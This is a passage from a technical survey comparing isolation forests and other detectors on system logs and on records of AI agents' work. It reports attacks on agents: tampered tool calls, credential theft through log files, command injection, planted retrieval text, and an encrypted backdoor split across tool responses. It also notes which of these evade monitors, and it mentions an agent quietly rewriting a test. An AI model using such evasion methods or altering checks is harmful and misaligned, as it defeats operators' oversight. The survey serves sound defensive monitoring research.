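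The GitHub repository *anomaly detection log datasets* contains the code and results. For HDFS, several simple detectors were trained on about 1% of the normal sessions. One compared each new session's event counts with those in the training sessions and reached an F1 of 0.956. A detector based on adjacent pairs of events reached 0.854, so adding information about order made the result worse. On BGL, a rule that flagged any line whose event type was absent from a sample of 43,992 normal lines reached an F1 of 0.993. It missed 166 of 348,698 anomalous lines and raised 4,912 false alarms on more than four million normal ones.

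The forest's 0.802 on HDFS looks less impressive beside these figures, although the comparison is not quite fair because the simple detectors were trained only on normal sessions. Still, the comparison suggests that event counts contain nearly all the information needed to find the anomalies, and that the forest does not use all of it.

One possible reason is that 3,182 of the 16,838 anomalous sessions in the GitHub data (19%) have the same counts as the most common normal session, except for one extra event. A detector that compares whole rows can identify that combination of counts as new. A forest can separate these sessions from the normal one only when a split happens to use the column for the extra event.

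The near-perfect result on BGL seems to conflict with an earlier finding. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) reports that several unsupervised methods, including an isolation forest, did poorly on the same log, and concludes that BGL's anomalies closely resemble normal lines. The difference is most likely due to the training data. Once that data includes anomalous lines, their event types are no longer new, and the simple rule stops working. Nyyssölä and colleagues found the same with their out-of-vocabulary detector, which did no better than guessing unless they first removed the anomalies from the training data. BGL's anomalies are therefore easy to detect only when the operator has a clean sample of normal lines.

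Researchers also disagree about how to divide a log for testing. If they shuffle it first, the training data includes events that happened after some of the test events, which could make a detector look better than it would be in use. *LogCDM* (2026), which presents a small neural detector, reports that its F1 fell by 0.054 on HDFS and 0.095 on BGL when the log was split chronologically. Nyyssölä and colleagues found a similar effect for a decision tree trained on labels, whose AUROC rose from 0.867 to 0.950 with shuffling. But their four unsupervised detectors averaged 0.625 without shuffling and 0.617 with it, so shuffling is probably not a major reason to distrust the forest's published scores.

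### The AWS study

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) reports the best recent figures for an isolation forest on security logs. The forest detected the misuse of stolen credentials on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with 94.4% precision, 91.2% recall and an AUROC of 0.971.

Pandey and colleagues used only synthetic data. They generated 8,500 records in the format of CloudTrail, the service's log of requests. Each record describes a single request, so the test involved no sequences of events. Normal activity makes up 60% of the records, marginal activity 25% and attacks 15%.

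Each record has eight features, and several are already judgements about risk. One is a 0-to-100 reputation score for the sender's network address, and others mark whether the login time or country is unusual for that user. According to the paper, each label corresponds to a range of a risk score, which is a weighted sum of the eight features plus a small contribution from the forest's output. If so, the test mostly measured whether the forest could reproduce a formula calculated from its own inputs.

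This would also explain why the forest (F1 score 0.928) did as well as XGBoost (0.926), which was trained on the labels. The data can't support Pandey and colleagues' inference that organisations without labelled attacks can get essentially the same performance as those with them, because the simulated attacks were built to be unusual in the features that the forest received.

The researchers also set the cutoff so that the forest flagged 15% of records, the true share of attacks, which an operator would not know. If only 1% of real requests were attacks and the forest still flagged 15%, at most one in fifteen flagged requests would be an attack.

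The simulated attackers who imitated their victims were the hardest to catch. They copied the user's login times, connected from the right country and kept their request rate at 80% of the user's average. The full system, which combines the forest with the weighted features, missed 45 of these 280 attacks, compared with 13 of 325 in which the attackers only slowed their requests. Pandey and colleagues call their results indicative rather than validated and say tests on real logs should come next.

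### When event counts are enough

The forest's best results on real logs came from HDFS, where the program repeats the same work. The GitHub analysis found that 300,011 of the 558,223 normal sessions have identical event counts. The order of events varies more, with 21,690 different sequences among the normal sessions but only 257 different sets of counts. The three most common normal sequences contain the same 22 events and differ only in the position of one. Discarding the order therefore removes harmless variation and leaves the normal sessions tightly grouped.

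Many faults in HDFS also change the counts greatly. The most common anomalous sequence has only two events, presumably because the operation stopped early. The faults in LO2Token, a log from one component of a larger web system, are subtler. Nyyssölä and colleagues found that the lines typical of a failed run also appear in successful runs, but in much smaller numbers. The out-of-vocabulary detector performed badly on this log because none of the words were new.

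It also matters whether the set of event types stays fixed. On Liberty, a third supercomputer log, the out-of-vocabulary detector was nearly perfect when trained on clean data, while the forest scored poorly. Nyyssölä and colleagues suspect that the log's later lines contained many terms that the forest could not use because they were absent from its training data.

Even a very regular program is regular only under particular conditions, so Forrest and colleagues expected to need a separate database for each program, software version, configuration and pattern of use. When they compared six-call sequences from other programs with the sendmail database, the mismatch rate was 4.8% for a web server and 31.5% for the file-transfer program ftp, though neither was under attack. A coding agent may run several such programs in one session, depending on its task.

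## Which features of an agent's log carry the signal?

Event counts work well when a program repeats the same few operations, as HDFS does. An agent's work varies much more, but its log can hold more than counts. An operator can record four kinds of information, each of which could reveal different misbehaviour.

| Recorded information | What it could reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and counts | endless loops, a rarely used tool, a burst of installations | which file or address a call concerned |
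| Timing and token use (how much text the model reads and writes) | stuck or runaway sessions | what the agent did in that time |
| Arguments and responses | a read of live settings, a rewritten test, instructions planted in a web page | anything a tool does without reporting it |
| Operating-system events | a tool that secretly opens a password file or contacts an unknown server | why the agent called the tool |

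The first two rows are metadata features, which describe the calls without using their text. Content features are numbers computed from the text of arguments and responses. In the invoice session, metadata features would show the package download, but the read of the live settings and the change to the test would appear only in content features.

### Metadata against content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared the two kinds of feature on the same sessions. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker interfered with the tool calls. The attacker changed only what the agent sent to the tool in 7.2% of the attacks, for example by substituting another file path. The attacker changed only the tool's response in 11.1%, and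 changed both in the other 81.9%.

The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. The hash is a number that usually changes when the arguments change but has no meaning itself. For the content features, a small language model turned the arguments and the response into embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

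A neural network trained on labelled sessions reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The attacks mostly changed what the calls contained rather than which tools were called. Zavrak also summarised each session's content as 1,536 numbers, the average and maximum of every embedding column. With these numbers, two simpler classifiers that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest, did even better, reaching 0.975 and 0.974.

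The gap between metadata and content may be smaller in practice. Zavrak's metadata left out timing, errors and token use, so fuller metadata could score higher than 0.640. The content figures may also be too high, because one language model, glm-4-flash, produced all the attacked sessions, while eight models produced the benign ones. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which model had run a session, but could not rule out that the embeddings did. If they did, the classifiers may have learned partly to recognise glm-4-flash's style.

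Results were weaker on ATBench, a second dataset with 502 safe and 497 unsafe sessions. Its sessions typically have only two or three tool calls, and its attacks are subtler. The best classifier, a random forest, reached 0.784.

Detection also depended on the kind of attack. In one test on RAS-Eval, the neural network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses, and 82% of those that changed only responses. It caught only 37% (21 of 57 sessions) of those that changed only arguments. Replacing one file path with another changes the embedding only slightly, by no more than ordinary calls differ from one another.

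All these detectors learned from labelled attacks. They show that the text carries the signal, but an isolation forest trained without labels might not detect it. RAS-Eval in its original proportions would not be a fair test, because 86% of its sessions are attacks and a forest would score them as normal.

### Shared tasks and scarce labels

RAS-Eval contains many sessions for each task. If sessions from the same task appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can learn which tools go with each task instead of what attacks have in common. Zavrak's main results on RAS-Eval therefore come from tasks absent from the training data. Zavrak also tested a slightly different network without this precaution.

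| Features | AUROC, separate tasks | AUROC, shared tasks | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

So a detector that seems good with metadata may have mostly memorised the tasks. An operator whose agents repeat a fixed set of jobs, and who has labelled sessions from those jobs, can expect results closer to the higher figures, but results on new tasks are likely to be closer to the lower ones.

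Zavrak also varied the share of training sessions that had labels. These results use content features.

| Share of labels | AUROC on RAS-Eval | AUROC on ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.584 | 0.508 |
| 5% | 0.707 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.635 |
| 25% | 0.827 | 0.681 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| 100% | 0.944 | 0.733 |

Ten percent of the RAS-Eval labels cover about 350 sessions, which a small team could plausibly read. With 1% of the labels, or about 35 sessions, the network did little better than guessing.

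Another version of the network was trained on benign sessions before any labelled attacks, but this did not make up for missing labels. With 10% of the labels, it scored only 0.686 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.800 for the network that used labels alone. This is weak evidence about isolation forests, which work quite differently, but it suggests that a model of normal sessions is not enough to identify attacks.

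### What operating-system events add

A tool can do things that never appear in its response. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, each in its own isolated container. They kept the agent's transcript, the list of tools available to it, and a log of 15 types of system call, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to another machine. An average session produced about 3,500 of these events.

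Each session was summarised in 86 numbers. The 29 application features include the length of the prompt, the number of tool calls and the share of calls that failed. The 57 system features include how often each type of call occurred and how many different files and outside addresses the session touched. The features leave out the names of files and addresses, so an attacker can't evade them by renaming a file. But, like parsed event types, they can't show which file the agent opened.

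King and colleagues tested ten detectors, including decision trees, fine-tuned language models and reviewing models given a few labelled examples. The table gives the ten detectors' average AUROC for some of the attacks. The language models read text versions of the two records instead of the 86 numbers.

| Attack | Application record | System events | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
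| Injecting shell commands | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Planting text in material the agent retrieves | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The first attack reads the credentials and writes to the log file, but neither action appears in the transcript. The third attack works entirely through text and causes no distinctive system calls. Some attacks, such as putting false information in a tool's response or hiding messages in the timing of calls, leave no trace in either the transcript or the system-call log.

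The detectors did worse on attack families absent from their training data. With both the application record and system events, XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.850. On the new families, it was 0.703 with the application record alone and 0.750 with system events alone.

These figures probably overstate what an operator would see, because King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if the attack's effect was visible in the recorded evidence. For about half of the attack designs (70 of 141), they looked for that effect only in system events. This makes system events look more informative than they would if labels came from another source.

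How well an isolation forest detects attacks also depends on how far they lie from normal sessions on each feature. In this data, most attacks were not extreme.

| Programs started in a session | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| 90th percentile | 24 | 26 |
| 99th percentile | 63 | 23,453 |

An isolation forest would easily flag a session that started 23,453 programs, but so would a fixed limit. Nine in ten malicious sessions started no more than 26 programs, which was also normal for benign sessions. The number of files opened follows a similar pattern. To find malicious sessions with ordinary counts, a detector needs other features or unusual combinations of them.

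System features can also depend on the agent's software. King and colleagues tried their detectors on 592 sessions from another language model running in a simpler agent program. The AUROC of one detector, TabPFN, fell from 0.874 in the original tests on new attack families to 0.662. They traced the drop to one column, the number of temporary file paths. Claude Code writes temporary files of its own, so the column was never zero in the original data, but it was zero in 57% of the new sessions. XGBoost was much less affected, with an AUROC of 0.842.

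### One odd call among twenty

Content features carried the most signal in Zavrak's tests, but embeddings have two drawbacks for an isolation forest. The first arises when the operator averages all of a session's call embeddings into one row.

Averaging the embeddings of a session's calls can hide one unusual call. Suppose a session has 20 calls, and the embedding of one lies 1 unit away from where an ordinary call's would be. The session's average moves by only 0.05 units. Averaging also reduces ordinary variation, but by less. If ordinary calls vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, the average of 20 calls has a standard deviation of 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. The unusual call is 5 standard deviations from normal, but the session's average is only about 1.1. If the averages follow a bell curve, about 13% of ordinary sessions would be at least that far out in the same direction.

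Real sessions are likely to be worse because their averages also vary by task, and averaging over more calls does not remove that variation.

The maximum of each column, which Zavrak's tree-based classifiers also received, can preserve a single unusually high value. That value may still not stand out, because the largest of 20 ordinary values is already fairly high, and an unusually low value doesn't change the maximum at all. Scoring each call separately keeps ordinary calls from diluting an odd one, but it misses collective anomalies, which are calls that are unusual only as a group.

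Part of the text may never reach the embedding. Zavrak cut each text to 512 characters, so an instruction planted near the end of a long web page would not have affected the features.

### One informative column among hundreds

The second problem is the number of columns. XGBoost and the random forest could use labels to find the useful ones among Zavrak's 1,536, but an isolation forest picks its columns at random.

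With the usual settings, a record passes through at most eight splits in each tree. Suppose that values vary in all 384 columns but only one column is informative. The chance that a record's path through a tree includes a split on that column is 1 − (383/384)⁸, or about 2%, so in a forest of 100 trees, only about two would test the record on it. Even if both isolated the record at the first split, the score of an otherwise average record would rise from 0.500 to about 0.506.

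| Features | Columns | Chance that a record's path tests one given column |
|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's metadata for one call | 36 | 20% |
| King and colleagues' full set | 86 | 8.9% |
| One embedding from the small model | 384 | 2.1% |
| Zavrak's averages and maxima | 1,536 | 0.5% |

Duplicate columns make this worse. King and colleagues' set includes the count, the logarithm of the count and the rate for each of 14 system calls. An isolation forest would make nearly half of its splits on these 42 columns and under 5% on the four that count addresses and file paths. The choice of columns therefore weights the features, even if the operator didn't intend it to.

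Assuming only one informative column is pessimistic, because embeddings usually spread a difference in meaning over many columns. If 40 of the 384 columns shifted, about 59% of paths would split on at least one of them. But each column would shift less, so a random split would be less likely to separate the record. Distance-based methods have an advantage here because they add up small differences across all columns.

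Tests on ordinary text fit this explanation. *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on seven datasets of emails, text messages, news and reviews. The embeddings came from BERT, an older language model, and from a newer OpenAI model. The table shows the average AUROC for three of the detectors. The local outlier factor compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours, and iNNE isolates records with spheres.

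| Detector | BERT embeddings (768 columns) | OpenAI embeddings (3,072 columns) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.642 | 0.571 |
| iNNE | 0.734 | 0.844 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.737 | 0.858 |

The newer OpenAI embeddings improved both distance-based methods but made the isolation forest worse. On spam emails, the forest's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.543, while iNNE's rose from 0.853 to 0.973. The embeddings clearly contained the information needed to detect the outliers, so the forest most likely failed because it chooses columns at random.

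Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, found a smaller gap across 33 types of embedding and 12 datasets. The isolation forest averaged 0.680, compared with 0.777 for a method that uses the distance to a record's third-nearest neighbour. With the best embedding for each dataset, the forest averaged 0.805 and the neighbour method 0.907.

Some differences in meaning barely show up as distance. In one of these datasets, positive film reviews were normal and negative ones were anomalies. The forest scored 0.482 and the nearest-neighbour method 0.568, both close to guessing. In a smaller test on the same reviews, a language model that read 100 normal examples and rated each new review scored 0.731. But it averaged only 0.559 over all 12 datasets, so reading the text directly helped mainly where the topic stayed the same and the attitude changed. Harmful and harmless commands about the same files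 may differ in a similar way.

### Features from inside a language model

A language model's internal numbers can also serve as features. In *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) tested whether these numbers make anomalies easier for an isolation forest to separate. They fed measurements from computer servers, pumps and two water systems into four language models, without first turning the measurements into words, and used the models' outputs as features. They then compressed the outputs to 512 columns and fitted a forest of 100 trees to the unfiltered test data.

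On average, the forest did better with features from any of the four models than with the raw measurements. Yet untrained models with random weights often did as well as the trained ones or better. On the pump data, for example, GPT-2's features gave an average AUROC of 0.669, while those from a random version of the same network gave 0.734. On the server data, however, Qwen2, another language model, gave 0.655 with its trained weights and 0.563 with random ones. Larger models did not help either. With two of the three ways of feeding in the data, a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters beat versions with 7 billion by 7 to 8 percentage points.

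Hermary and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the structure of the networks and little from their training. This may not hold for tool calls, which contain text that a trained model can interpret. But if a language model's features improve a forest's ranking of agent sessions, the operator should repeat the test with random weights before attributing the improvement to the model's training.

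## What has it caught and missed in tests on AI agents?

Zavrak and King and colleagues mostly tested detectors trained on labelled attacks. Five other studies from late 2025 and 2026 applied isolation forests to records of agents' work, with widely varying results. The forest found 97% of the anomalies in the best case, but in the worst case its alarms were right less often than random alarms would have been.

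Three of the five studies looked for mistakes and two for attacks. In two of the studies of mistakes, the agents went wrong by themselves. In the other three studies, the researchers injected the anomalies, so they also decided how much each one would stand out. None of the studies used logs from agents doing real work for a company or its customers.

### Repeated calls, errors and wrong turns

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, ran two teams of agents, one answering questions about the stock market and the other researching and writing documents. They varied the users' questions, the agents' instructions and the underlying language models, and collected 4,725 sessions from the first team and 894 from the second. (The paper gives the first total as 4,275, but its counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous sessions add up to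 4,725.)

A session counted as anomalous if it left the path an expert had set out for that question, called any agent or tool more than once, or produced an error. By this definition, 62% of the first team's sessions and 64% of the second's were anomalous.

The researchers described each session with 16 features, mostly metadata such as token use, running time and the number of steps, tools and agents. They fitted the forest on normal sessions only and tuned its settings on labelled normal and anomalous sessions. In the table, SVDD is a method that draws the smallest possible sphere around the normal sessions.

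| Detector | Fitted on | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | labelled sessions of both kinds | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | normal sessions | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Isolation forest | normal sessions | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| k-means | unlabelled sessions | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Flagging every session | nothing | 61.8% | 63.7% |

Based on the published scores, the forest caught 424 of 438 anomalies in the stock-market sessions and raised false alarms on 63 of 271 normal sessions, a false positive rate of 23%. On the other team's sessions, it caught 79 of 86 anomalies and raised false alarms on 8 of 49 normal sessions.

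The rule against repeated calls made this test easy. About half of the stock-market anomalies contained a repeat, and the features included the counts of total and distinct steps. A session with twelve steps, only nine of them distinct, must contain a repeat, so these two features nearly reveal the label. The same rule would make the invoice session anomalous because the agent ran the tests three times, though rerunning tests after an edit is good practice.

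Pathak and colleagues examined XGBoost's and SVDD's misses, but not the forest's. XGBoost missed 13 stock-market anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The typical miss was a short session in which the agents took a wrong path without repeating a call or causing an error, so its counts and timings looked normal. The forest used the same features, so its 14 misses were probably similar.

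### Wrong answers in puzzles

The natural errors in Ma and colleagues' benchmark have less effect on such counts. Their agents work through escape rooms, where they pick the real clue from among fakes, solve the maths or coding problem in it, find the instrument the clue refers to, convert the units and enter a new reading. A wrong answer at any step can take as many words and seconds as a right one.

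The forest scored one action at a time, with default settings and no labels. Its input columns held durations, token counts and a 384-number embedding of everything the agents had written so far. Most columns therefore described the session's history as much as the action itself.

The table gives two AUROC figures for some of the detectors. The first comes from ranking all actions together, and the second is the average result from ranking the actions within each of the seven types separately.

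| Detector | Labels used | AUROC, all actions together | AUROC, average within types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.494 | – |
| Local outlier factor | none | 0.378 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | none | 0.488 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | none | 0.543 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a reviewing model | none | 0.594 | 0.64 |
| One-class support vector machine | correct actions | 0.600 | 0.61 |
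| DOMINANT, a graph-based network | correct actions | 0.702 | 0.45 |
| DeepSAD, a neural network | 5% of the errors | 0.803 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | all | 0.878 | 0.78 |

The isolation forest was only slightly better than guessing on either measure. Its AUROC for individual types ranged from 0.47 (checking whether a puzzle was solved) to 0.60 (solving the maths or coding problem).

The two columns differ because some steps fail far more often than others. The agents entered a wrong final reading 43% of the time but picked a wrong clue only 3.5% of the time. A detector could therefore do well on all actions together by giving every final reading a high score, without telling right ones from wrong ones. This is probably why DOMINANT ranked best among the one-class detectors, since it did worse than guessing within single action types. The local outlier factor shows the opposite pattern and did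 better than the forest within types.

To turn scores into alarms, Ma and colleagues let each detector flag as many actions as there were errors, a number an operator would not know. About 28% of the isolation forest's flags were correct, compared with 18% for random scores. The forest's overall accuracy was 74%, lower than the roughly 80% achievable by flagging nothing.

### First, middle and last errors

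One error often leads to others. If an agent picks a fake clue, it will probably also compute the wrong number and enter the wrong reading. Ma and colleagues measured recall separately for the first, middle and last errors in such chains.

| Position of the error | Isolation forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Last | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The forest's recall seems to match XGBoost's in the first two rows, but recall does not measure false alarms. Since the forest could barely separate correct from incorrect actions of the same type, it most likely flagged many correct actions at those stages too. Solving a problem may take an unusual amount of text and time whether or not the answer is right.

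The 5% recall on last errors is well below the roughly 18% that random flagging would achieve, so the forest scored these errors as more normal than the average action. Chains often end with a wrong reading, and when more than two in five final readings are wrong, such errors are not rare. If they contain a plausible number in the usual format, they also look like correct readings.

### Which errors were easier to find

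Ma and colleagues describe two further patterns for groups of detectors but give no separate figures for the isolation forest. Detection was generally easier when the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4. The researchers count errors from models that follow the required output format among the hardest to find.

Detectors that had no labelled errors were often worse at finding mistakes that spoiled a puzzle than mistakes that did not. The reverse was true of detectors that had labelled errors, and fully supervised ones reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 on the mistakes that spoiled a puzzle. An operator who relies on unlabelled scoring may therefore catch a larger share of the harmless mistakes than of the serious ones.

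A small number of labels made a large difference for three detectors, which scored about 0.80 when 5% of the errors in the training data, about 135 actions, were labelled. A fourth detector with the same labels scored only 0.516. Gemma 4 models that received three correct and three wrong examples scored between 0.57 and 0.63. The largest took 6.2 hours to process 1,345 sessions, while the detectors that work on tables of numbers took about five minutes each.

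### Invalid steps added to good plans

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested detectors on injected mistakes. GPT-5 added one to three steps that did not belong to each of a set of good sessions. For example, it added "Search for new applications to download" to a telecom task about roaming charges and a new phone. The test set had 836 altered sessions and 1,000 good ones, so 45.5% of the sessions were altered.

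The isolation forest received one row per session, the average of the embeddings of that session's steps. The table compares the forest with other detectors, including Trajectory Guard, a neural network that checks whether the steps suit the task and follow a plausible order.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | under 1 ms |
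| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | – |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Phi-3-mini, a reviewing model | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2, a reviewing model | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| GPT-4o mini, a reviewing model | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5, a reviewing model | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
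| Flagging every session | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 | – |

The forest flagged 70% of the altered sessions (a recall of 0.70) but about 78% of the good ones, so an operator would have done better to pick sessions at random. Its precision was 0.43, with roughly 775 of its approximately 1,360 flags on good sessions.

Advani blames the averaging, but the added steps were also ordinary in themselves. Searching for applications is normal for a telecom agent, and it is odd here only because the customer did not ask for it. The forest, unlike the reviewing models and Trajectory Guard, was not given the task, so it could not have recognised these contextual anomalies even with a separate row for each step.

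Trajectory Guard's own figures may be too high. GPT-5 wrote the anomalies, and Advani acknowledges that testing a detector on such data risks circularity. Trajectory Guard's F1 also fell from 0.96 on sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 on sessions of more than ten.

### A program hidden in tool responses

In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) staged an attack that no single log entry contains in full. The attacker controls four of the tools that a team of agents uses, and splits an encrypted program into four fragments. Each tool does its normal job but appends one fragment to its response. The agents ignore the fragments, which look like noise, and finish the user's task. A separate component controlled by the attacker then collects the fragments from the agents' memory, decrypts them and runs the program.

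The researchers recorded 2,082 sessions with five language models and two sets of tools, one for searching a database and one for fetching weather, news and locations. They labelled a session unsafe only if the hidden program ran after it, which happened for 428 sessions (21%). Another 553 sessions contained fragments but the attack failed, often because the agent had not called all four tools. The remaining 1,101 contained no fragments.

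Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained the forest only on clean sessions, using text statistics averaged over each session. Its AUROC stayed below 0.7 when the training and test sessions used the same mix of tools, and it did no better than guessing when trained on one set of tools and tested on the other. A one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor failed in the same way. Gradient boosting, a supervised method, reached an AUROC of 0.988 on the same mix of tools.

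The labels explain part of the forest's low score. A detector that recognised fragments perfectly but could not tell whether the attack would succeed would score the 428 unsafe sessions the same as the 553 failed attacks. Its AUROC would be about 0.83, still well above the forest's.

Yet the fragments were conspicuous, because encrypted text has an unusual mix of characters and makes a response longer. A supervised detector that scored each response separately on three character statistics caught 94% of the successful attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 1% on sessions without fragments. It caught all of them when it could also use the response's length. An isolation forest that scored single responses on the same few features might have done well, but the study does not include that test.

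Such a forest would still depend on the attacker being careless. When the researchers rewrote the fragments as ordinary English words in a second version of the logs, the single-response detector caught 78% of the attacks with the length column and 30% without it.

Using models to review the sessions did not help against this attack. Qwen2.5, a small model, caught about 1% of the unsafe sessions. Llama 3.2 caught 56%, but only 19% of the sessions it flagged were unsafe, which is below the base rate of unsafe sessions. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 92% of all sessions. The agents did nothing wrong in any of these sessions, so a model that checks their conduct has no misconduct to detect.

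### Tampered screens

The forest did better against the attacks in Uddin and Hajira (2026), *AegisUI*, where the records are descriptions of screens rather than logs of tool calls. An agent that designs a screen for its user sends a structured description of buttons, forms and tables, and a program on the user's device draws them. All the descriptions in the test were synthetic. Uddin and Hajira generated 3,000 harmless ones and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering harmless descriptions in five ways.

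| Attack | Number | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow anomaly | 258 | approves a request before anyone has checked it |
| Phishing | 232 | adds fields that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| Data leakage | 228 | connects a display to private records |
| Manipulative labels | 207 | puts a harmless label on a destructive button |
| Layout abuse | 75 | adds 15 to 40 filler items in deeply nested boxes |

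They described each screen with 18 numbers, such as its size, its depth of nesting and the number of sensitive words in it. A quarter of the 3,200 training screens were malicious, and they fitted an isolation forest of 300 trees to all of them without labels. On the 800 test screens, the isolation forest reached an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.863 for an autoencoder trained only on harmless screens and 0.952 for a random forest trained with labels.

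At the cutoff the software set, the isolation forest caught 87 of 200 malicious screens and raised 28 false alarms on 600 harmless ones. The autoencoder caught 147 with 39 false alarms. Uddin and Hajira report that the forest mainly catches screens with extreme measurements and misses those whose measurements stay within the normal range. One or two relabelled buttons among twenty items leave a screen's measurements within that range.

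They broke the results down by attack only for the random forest, which caught every case of layout abuse and had the most trouble with manipulative labels. Only about 15 of the 200 malicious test screens involved layout abuse, so at least 70 of the isolation forest's 87 catches must have come from other attacks. Phishing screens are likely candidates, since they add both items and sensitive words.

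The researchers also designed the features with the attacks in mind, which made detection easier. One feature counts sensitive words, another shows whether a display uses sensitive data, and a third measures how often a harmless label hides a risky action. These features resemble the ready-made judgements about risk that the AWS study gave its forest. The researchers describe their results as a controlled baseline, not a guarantee for real use.

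### The same scores at a lower base rate

Precision in these studies ranges from 28% to 91%, but the share of bad records ranges from about 20% to 64%, so the precision figures are not directly comparable, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out. For every test with enough published figures, the table gives an estimate, based on recall and the false positive rate, of what precision would be if only 1% of records were bad.

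| Test | Share bad | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market | 62% | 97% | 23% | 87% | 4% |
| Pathak and colleagues, research and writing | 64% | 92% | 16% | 91% | 5% |
| Ma and colleagues | about 20% | 28% | 16% | 28% | 2% |
| Advani | 46% | 70% | 78% | 43% | 1% |
| Uddin and Hajira | 25% | 44% | 5% | 76% | 9% |

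In the original tests, the forest had lower precision on the tampered screens than on the stock-market sessions. If only 1% of cases were anomalous, its precision would be higher on the tampered screens, because its false positive rate there was much lower, but about ten of every eleven alarms would still be false.

The calculation assumes that the forest would stay the same. Ma and colleagues, and Uddin and Hajira, fitted their forests on data with many anomalies. A forest fitted on data with only 1% anomalies might rank those anomalies higher because they would be rarer.

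### Volume, format and length

In the tests where the forest did well, the anomalies changed amounts that its columns measured directly. Repeated calls and errors raised the step and tool counts in the stock-market sessions, and the attacks on screens often added items. Both tests used fewer than 20 columns, so each tree had a reasonable chance of splitting on a useful one. The forest did poorly in both tests that used embeddings.

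Malformed outputs are also easy to detect, so Ma and colleagues left them out of part of their analysis. A typical example is invalid JSON, which breaks the rules of a common format for passing data between programs. An operator hardly needs an isolation forest to catch it, because any program that reads JSON will reject it. The encrypted fragments were also unusual in form, but the forest missed most of that signal because each row of its data described a whole session.

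Unusual length is a less dependable clue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured how well length alone identifies failed sessions, though it did not test an isolation forest. The agent in the study handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. In 596 of 660 sessions, it failed without any crash or error code, usually by giving up and handing the customer to a human.

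| Signal | AUROC, airline | AUROC, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.769 | 0.585 |

Failed sessions with airline customers were long because the agent worked longer before giving up, while failed sessions with retail customers were slightly shorter than successful ones. An isolation forest gives high scores to both very long and very short sessions, so the user would not have to specify in advance whether failures run long or short, but it would also flag successful sessions at either extreme. Nine in ten of these sessions failed, so a forest fitted on the unfiltered log would learn mainly the patterns of failed sessions.

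A reviewing model did no better here, with an AUROC of 0.433, partly because a successful session can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. Naagarajan and Streif reached 0.787 by measuring how far the agent's internal numbers at each step lay from those of successful sessions. Their AUROC fell to 0.624 on failures in which no tool had reported an error. Their method is a form of one-class training and requires access to the language model's internals.

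## What happens when normal behaviour changes with each task?

Most tests on agents have fitted and scored the forest on sessions with the same tasks and tools. Deployed agents regularly get new tasks, tools and underlying models, so a forest fitted on last month's work may misjudge today's. In a survey by the security company Abnormal AI, nearly half of the security professionals said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*).

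### The first database migration

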